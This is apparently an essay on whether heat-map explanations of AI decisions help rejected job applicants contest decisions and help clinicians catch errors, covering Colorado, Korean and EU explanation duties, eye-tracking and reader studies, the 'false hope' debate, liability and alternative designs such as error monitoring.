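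A rejected job applicant would clearly benefit from the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, which defines an adverse outcome to include a decision that denies someone's "selection for" an opportunity. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the employer must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can also request the personal data the tool used, have factual errors corrected, and ask for meaningful human review.

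An employer who gave an applicant a shaded résumé would still have to write a plain-language description of the tool's role. But the shading might help the applicant use the other rights. If it fell on a job title that the software had clearly garbled, the applicant would know which fact to correct. The patient's position is weaker still. The law covers access to healthcare services, eligibility for them and their cost, so an insurer's automated refusal to pay for a scan looks like an adverse outcome, but a scan that the software misread probably isn't one.

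Colorado's attorney general filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. According to Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, the drafts propose detailed standards for when a tool "materially influences" a decision, what the notice after a bad outcome must contain, and what counts as "meaningful human review". The standard for human review may matter most to the applicant, because a reviewer who rereads the résumé with the same words shaded may simply repeat the recruiter's decision.

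### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, including systems used in healthcare and hiring. Companies that supply or use such systems must have a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the data used to train the system. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Separately, Korea's data protection law has let people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions since March 2024.

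The Korean applicant could argue that shaded words aren't criteria. "Experience with Python, at least three years" is a criterion, and shading the word "Python" leaves the reader to guess it. But the AI Act requires an explanation only as far as one is technically possible. A company could reply that its model has no criteria that anyone can state, and that attention weights are the best it can do. A European company can't use that defence, because the CJEU ruled that a complicated system doesn't relieve a company of its duty to explain.

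### Do these duties produce decoration?

Critics of explanation duties worry that companies will meet them with untested displays. A company that has to explain thousands of decisions wants explanations its software can produce automatically, and any model with an attention step has weights that can be shown as a coloured map. Most of the legal wording ("clear", "meaningful", "interpret") describes an explanation's effect on readers, who judge it by whether it seems plausible. Engineers are already treating the display as enough to meet the duty. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to complying with Article 13, lists explainability techniques as directly providing the information that the article requires.

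An untested display can be worse than none. In an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, highlighting job-related words made a model look fairer, and Pruthi and colleagues kept a model's use of gender from showing in its highlights. A company with a biased tool and a legal duty to explain it has a motive to hide the bias in a similar way, and could do so, perhaps unintentionally, by picking the display that draws the fewest complaints.

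Defenders of the duty to explain reply that without it people would get no explanation. CK learned that the agency's account contradicted the refusal only because the agency had to give an account. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. Even a bad explanation can be useful evidence. If an employer writes that it rejected an applicant because of a gap in employment, and the tool gives the same score with the gap filled, the applicant can show that the employer's statement was false.

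This reply works for CK's case, but the case also shows how long contesting a decision can take. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency provided nothing further, the city authority declined to enforce the ruling, and the CJEU gave its answer in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian ruling. The dispute was over a €10 phone contract, but a job applicant would face the added problem that the opening doesn't stay open that long.

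The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of explanation. The defenders are right about explanations that someone can check, such as what-if statements. A company takes a risk in making one because it can turn out to be false. But the critics are right about heat maps, which commit the company to very little. If an applicant proves that removing "Python" barely changes the score, the employer can answer that the colours only showed what the model "paid attention to", which may be true.

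What-if statements also have a weakness, because the company chooses which ones to report. An employer could tell the applicant that five more years of experience would have been enough and leave out that a different postcode would have been too. Letting applicants choose some of the changes would help. Kalff and Simbeck's experiment also suggests that people may like such statements without understanding the system much better.

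The Austrian court's expert proposed a fuller remedy for CK. The agency would disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. It would also list scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the calculation against other people's. The CJEU held that disclosing a formula alone would not be enough. It also held that a company claiming trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that automatically ruled out access in such cases.

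A person can get a short explanation in plain words, and a judge or regulator can get enough of the underlying material to test whether the explanation is true. A heat map is too vague for an applicant to contest and contains too little information for an expert to check the applicant's score.

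## Whether a heat map gives the person in charge real oversight

The radiologist or recruiter who sees the AI's answer first can stop a wrong decision that the patient or applicant could only contest afterward. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight depends on that person. A heat map helps them only if it contains information about whether the output is wrong, and if they look at it, understand it, and can act on it in time.

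Failing at any one of these breaks the chain, so the chances multiply:

share of errors that the map helps someone catch = share where the map looks odd × share of those where the person looks × share of those where they understand × share of those where they can act

Suppose the map looks odd in 30% of the AI's errors, and the doctor looks at 80% of those maps, understands 70% of the ones they look at, and has the time and authority to act on 90% of the ones they understand. The map would help with 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 15% of the errors. If the doctor looked at every map, that would rise only to 19%, and even a perfect doctor with unlimited time could not use the map to catch more than 30%. Doctors also catch errors from the scan itself or from talking to the patient, but those don't count as oversight provided by the map.

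### Which errors a map can reveal

A heat map is most likely to expose an error when the model used the wrong part of the image. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on healthcare AI, shows a brain scan that a model correctly classified as having a tumour. An explanation method called ReX, which does not use attention weights, marked the eyeball. This flaw is common enough in brain imaging that developers began deleting eyes and skulls from scans before training. Any doctor could spot a marked eyeball, just as Wollek's radiologists spotted the chest tubes. But a doctor who rejected the model's answer because of the map would have missed a tumour.

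A heat map is much less useful when the model relies on a plausible part of the image but misclassifies it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes that supposedly came from an AI and then, at least two weeks later, without them. On 12 X-rays with no lesion, the researchers had drawn a box around something people often mistake for one, such as overlapping ribs or a nipple shadow. One radiologist judged 7 of these 12 correctly without the boxes and only 2 with them. The other two made no mistakes without the boxes, but with them one made one mistake and the other made two. A heat map on a nipple shadow would look just as sensible as the box did, because the shadow resembles a nodule.

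A heat map also can't expose a finding that the model missed altogether. Another 12 of the X-rays had a lesion but no box. The radiologist who had trusted the false boxes found 8 of these lesions in the session without boxes and only 2 in the session with them, probably because they took a missing box as an all-clear. The other two radiologists found slightly more in the session with boxes (8 rather than 7, and 7 rather than 5). With three readers and a dozen X-rays of each kind, the experiment can't show how common the problem is, but even one radiologist who makes this mistake could miss lesions on many X-rays.

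Recruiters have this problem on a larger scale. If a tool ranks 200 applicants and the recruiter opens only the top 30, highlights on those 30 résumés can't reveal a good applicant ranked 150th.

*TrustNet*, which describes a program for finding strokes on CT scans, reports more hopeful results. Its developers made heat maps for six randomly chosen scans. When the program correctly found a stroke, the colour lay on the damaged tissue. In false alarms it lay on unimportant areas, and in missed strokes it was diffuse or misplaced. However, the maps of healthy brains also highlighted unimportant areas, or almost nothing, so a doctor would struggle to tell a missed stroke from a healthy brain. Six scans are also weak evidence compared with Chapagai's much larger chest X-ray study, whose results were less encouraging.

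Even a heat map that looks odd more often when the AI is wrong changes the odds of an error less than one might expect. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the map looks odd in 30 of those and in 90 of the 900 cases the AI gets right. The AI is then wrong in 30 of the 120 cases with an odd map, or 25%, and in 70 of the 880 with a normal map, or 8%, compared with 10% overall. A doctor who sees an odd map therefore has good reason to check again but little reason to overrule the AI, and a normal map should reassure the doctor very little.

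Surgeons who tried several displays in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction score. One complained that you know the AI "is looking there but not whether it's confident". Another said the maps concentrated on the most obvious anatomy rather than the transitional areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

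### Whether people look

The best-known evidence on where doctors look when an AI explains its advice comes from intensive care and doesn't involve heat maps. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a dose that supposedly came from an AI, along with four explanations, such as the most important features and examples from the training data. Some of the suggested doses were unsafe.

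The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking more at the recommendation itself. Each explanation got about 94 of these fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Other writers have overstated this finding. Ud Din and colleagues cite the study as showing that physicians don't look more at "saliency explanations" when the advice is unsafe. The explanations were not saliency maps, and doctors did look at them about a quarter more when the advice was unsafe, though Nagendran and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had too few doctors to detect a difference. They found that doctors looked more at the advice itself when it was unsafe, with no clear sign that they turned to the explanations for help. The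 doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was were also unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

*Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, a preliminary study of dental X-rays, also found that dentists spent little time looking at the software's panels. Adding the AI raised that time from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds, while they spent around 54 seconds on the X-ray itself. This is probably the right balance, since the evidence is in the X-ray, but it leaves dentists only a few seconds to take in an explanation.

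Marks on the image itself attract the eye. When a box in Matsumoto's experiment correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer, and covered more of the lungs. This goes against the worry that a mark stops people from searching the rest of the image. But Matsumoto and colleagues cite a mammography study in which radiologists with AI support covered less of the breast. In their own experiment, the radiologists always had the boxes in the first session, so they may have searched more partly because the images were new. The gaze analysis also covered only correct boxes, so it doesn't show how people respond to wrong ones, which is what oversight depends on.

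### Whether people understand what they see

Clinicians can think they understand a display and still get it wrong. For *Translating the machine* (2025), Wysocki, Mak and colleagues interviewed 27 clinicians about AI analyses of retinal scans. Twenty worked in eye care, and seven were cancer doctors, whose drugs can damage the eye. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians often overestimated how well they understood the study's six kinds of AI output.

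Experience seemed to help when the case was complex and the AI was wrong. In those cases, explanations correctly lowered experienced clinicians' trust, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. All groups said they lacked the knowledge to work with AI and wanted more training.

Clinicians in genetics, who use photographs of faces to help diagnose rare syndromes, also seem to have trouble with heat maps. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) showed clinicians saliency maps and a separate display of how relevant each region of the face was. The clinicians rated the two almost alike and used the names interchangeably in their comments. Clinicians who don't distinguish between the two displays are unlikely to know what the colours mean in each.

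Researchers often measure understanding by asking people to rate it, which has limits. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024), 22 of 27 participants rated the comprehensibility of Grad-CAM maps as "positive". But the researchers counted a score of 3 as positive, and only nine people gave a 4 or a 5. It would be better to test whether people can use the map. For example, a researcher could cover the red area, ask the doctor whether the model's score will go up, go down or stay the same, and then run the model to check the answer.

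### Whether people can act in time

Laboratory experiments can't show whether a busy doctor can use a heat map. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) studied one in use in two California emergency departments during the first wave of the pandemic. The program coloured each chest X-ray by the probability of pneumonia at every point, from 0% to 100%. The map was the output of a network trained to outline affected tissue, rather than a Grad-CAM or attention map, so a doctor can say what the colours mean. It took about four minutes to appear.

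Forty-five doctors answered surveys about 202 X-rays, and most found the tool easy to use. In 41 of the surveys (20%) the doctor said it had contributed to a decision:

| Decision the tool contributed to | Surveys |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Further tests | 11 |
| How long the patient stayed in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

In this study's survey, emergency doctors given Grad-CAM maps said that the tool had affected the final diagnosis in 6 of the 202 cases. Several also reported ordering COVID-19 tests because of it, and some of those tests came back positive. The survey therefore does not support Ud Din and colleagues' description of the study as showing that the doctors did not change their diagnoses. The study never compared diagnoses made with and without the map, so it can't show that the map changed nothing, or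 that any changes were improvements.

More importantly for oversight, nobody recorded what happened when the program was wrong. This must have been fairly often, since in earlier tests it had raised a false alarm on about 27% of X-rays without pneumonia. The tool was labelled for investigational use only, and emergency doctors who disagreed with it were free to ignore it. In most cases they seem to have done what they would have done without it.

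Checking also takes time. The boxes in Matsumoto's experiment added 4.9 seconds to each correctly marked X-ray, or about eight minutes per 100 X-rays. A hospital can plan for that time, but one that buys the software to read more X-rays per hour has probably already allotted it to the extra X-rays.

Authority matters as much as time. If a recruiter has to justify in writing every departure from the tool's ranking, but can follow the ranking without explanation, the employer formally allows oversight while making it harder to exercise.

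### The dispute over "false hope"

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made a well-known case against relying on AI explanations in patient care. They argued that current methods are unlikely to earn health workers' trust, make decisions transparent or help reduce bias when the decision is about an individual patient. Supporters of explainable AI had promised all three benefits. The paper recommends testing models thoroughly instead, both where developers built them and elsewhere.

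*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Babic and colleagues, makes a related argument, cautioning against requiring after-the-fact explanations for opaque medical models. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, the objection is that the opaque model still makes the decision, while the explanation gives people the false impression that they understand it. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding". The clinicians who overrated their own comprehension in Wysocki's study seem to be an example.

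Part of the problem is that a heat map shows where the model found something relevant but not what it found there, as Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. If the map highlights a lump, the model may have used the lump's edge, its brightness, or the fact that somebody zoomed in on it.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) defends explanations against experts who doubt their reliability. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, by Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, lists the expected benefits in intensive care, including confidence among doctors and patients, fairness and safety. Confidence is the weakest of these arguments, since an explanation can just as easily raise a doctor's confidence in a wrong answer. Better arguments for explanations rely on uses other than judging one patient's result.

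The best use of heat maps is finding faults in a model. Maps revealed the problems with the eyeball and the chest tube, and a developer who looks through a few hundred maps doesn't need each one to be reliable. If colour falls on a tube in 60 of them, the pattern is worth investigating even if ten of the 60 are misleading. This works for developers and for hospitals testing a product before they buy it, and it doesn't conflict with Ghassemi's position, which concerns individual patients. Maps can still miss faults, though. Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations failed to reveal false cues that a model had learned.

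Trainees might also learn from heat maps. In one case from Sümer's study, the AI correctly recognised Noonan syndrome, and clinicians who saw explanations improved more than those who saw only the prediction. An expert explained that the map drew attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. A trainee could remember that sign for the next patient. But a trainee would learn just as readily from a map that marked the wrong feature, so a teacher should choose the examples.

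Finally, people may need explanations to contest decisions, and testing alone can't provide them. Heat maps serve this purpose badly, for the reasons discussed in the case of the rejected applicant, but those reasons don't count against explaining decisions in other ways.

Ghassemi's argument is very strong against using today's heat maps to decide whether to believe a single result, and the evidence since 2021 has mostly strengthened it. It is much weaker against showing the maps to people who build, buy or audit a model, so the two camps could agree on a good deal.

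### Who takes the blame

A heat map that doesn't help a doctor catch errors may still make the doctor look responsible for them. Suppose a hospital buys a tool under a contract that leaves the final diagnosis to the clinician. The tool misses a cancer, the radiologist agrees with it, and the patient sues. The vendor can reply that it supplied an explanation and that the radiologist had every chance to disagree. The stored map might also become evidence against the radiologist, since in hindsight anybody can see that the colour was in an odd place. Critics call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

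It is reasonable to hold radiologists responsible for diagnoses they make with AI, because somebody has to be responsible and they are trained to read the X-ray without it. If doctors could blame the software whenever they agreed with it, they would have less reason to check it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, asks when doctors are justified in using the output of an opaque model at all. If an institution considers that use justified whenever a qualified person signs off, it has recorded who is responsible without asking whether that person could have recognised a wrong output.

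A fairer rule would compare the doctor with a competent colleague who had the same display and the same amount of time. Researchers can estimate what colleagues would do by giving them wrong advice in experiments. If most radiologists follow a certain kind of wrong suggestion, as they did in several of the mammogram studies, it makes little sense to blame the one on duty, and responsibility should shift towards the people who chose the display and set the workload. If nine out of ten colleagues would have caught the error, the doctor's mistake is harder to excuse.

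### What else could help

Researchers have tried several other designs, mostly on small groups. The figures for past cases (16 clinicians), arguments, counterfactual images and clinical concepts come from Ud Din's review, and those for unaided reading come from Pesapane's experiment in Milan.

| Design | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the image unaided before seeing the AI's answer | 6 breast radiologists | Followed an altered grade in 33.9% of readings, against 36.1% when they saw the grade first |
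| Card pointing back to the X-ray | 56 people with clinical training | Rejected wrong advice in 56.5% of cases, against 51.2% without the card |
| Similar images from earlier patients | 10 clinicians | Average error of 14.3 days, against 15.7 with the AI's estimate alone (not significant) |
| Similar past cases | 16 clinicians | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| Arguments for and against a diagnosis | 10 clinicians | Trust matched the AI's reliability better, and accuracy improved |
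| Counterfactual images | 118 people without medical expertise | Better understanding, trust and satisfaction than with heat maps |
| Clinical concepts | 46 clinicians in six hospitals | Clinicians judged the explanations useful in about three quarters of cases |

Reading the image unaided first is the cheapest of these remedies, but in Milan it did little to stop radiologists from following wrong grades, and it did not protect the physicians in Prinster's study either. People seem willing to give up an opinion they have just formed. A first reading does leave a record, though. A hospital that stores the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the final one can count how often doctors dropped a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer.

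The most direct attempt to get people to check is a card that names a region to inspect and a sign to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card has no heat map and gives no verdict of its own. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung, with AI advice that was wrong six times. Half of the participants could open the card.

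The card seems to have improved how people looked more than how well they understood. When the advice was wrong, people with the card moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 without it, and spent 5.1 seconds on the X-ray instead of 4.3. The gain in rejected errors was about nine cases out of 168, and the researchers don't count it as an improvement in diagnosis. Guessing would have rejected half of the wrong advice, so neither group did well. By the study's figures, participants with the card who checked something still accepted the wrong answer about a third of the time.

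Some explanations show the doctor similar images for comparison. Nicolson and colleagues had ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image, something they don't normally do by eye. Each judged 65 images unaided, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the scan to parts of earlier scans and marked them with heat maps. It was meant to follow reasoning a clinician might use, such as that this foetus is 30 weeks old because it looks like another one of 30 weeks.

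Seeing the model's estimate cut clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, and adding the explanation improved it little further. The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. After seeing them, one clinician went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and another went from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less, and neither age nor experience predicted which. Clinicians' confidence still rose slightly.

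The experiment also shows how far a first opinion moves. The researchers measured this by:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

On average, clinicians moved 65% of the way from their own estimate to the model's, so one who first said 200 days and then saw a model estimate of 220 would typically settle on 213. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, with an error of 9.4 days on its own, so moving towards it was usually right, but their combined result was still worse than the model's. A person who oversees a model like this adds value only by spotting the few cases where it is badly wrong, and averaging their estimate with the model's is a poor way to do that.

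Showing arguments for and against looks promising because the doctor has to weigh them before answering, but a study of ten clinicians can't establish much. Counterfactual images show how the scan would have to change for the model to change its answer, for instance the same lung without the cloudy area. This comes close to the what-if statements that the CJEU suggested. However, the 118 participants who viewed them weren't clinicians, and they mostly reported how they felt about the displays. Nicolson and colleagues also warn that the programs that generate such images can't guarantee medically plausible results.

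Concept-based explanations name a feature that a doctor would recognise, such as an anatomical landmark, so they partly supply the "what" that a heat map lacks. In Ud Din's review, seven radiologists graded prostate scans more accurately with an interactive version, while ten others had rated heat maps for similar scans poorly. But in another small study, with six readers, explanations based on features and typical examples raised confidence in the AI's answers whether they were right or wrong. A named feature can also be wrong, and it sounds more definite than a patch of colour.

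All of these designs still require monitoring of error rates, which extends Ghassemi's emphasis on testing. Suppose a hospital checks a random 200 of the AI's answers each month against the eventual diagnosis and expects 20 errors. The count will usually fall between 12 and 28 by chance. If the true error rate doubles, perhaps because of a new scanner, the count will be around 40 and somebody will notice. No doctor looking at one heat map after another could reliably detect such a change. But if only 20 of the 200 patients are, say, under 30, a doubled error rate among them means about four errors instead of two, which is impossible to tell from chance, so the hospital would have to collect those cases for longer.

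Monitoring a model's errors doesn't protect the current patient, and it can take months to get a reliable diagnosis to check against. It works best alongside heat maps, which have done well at helping specialists find out why a model fails. If the error count jumps, a specialist can look through the maps of the wrong cases for a common cause, such as a marker that a new scanner prints in the corner of its images.

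A hospital can also test the people who oversee the AI. Airport security does this with its screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into bag scans and counting how many they catch. With the staff's agreement, a radiology department could add X-rays with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong AI answers to a practice list, then compare how many errors people catch with the heat map on and off. This would measure all four conditions at once, on the department's own scans and at its usual pace.
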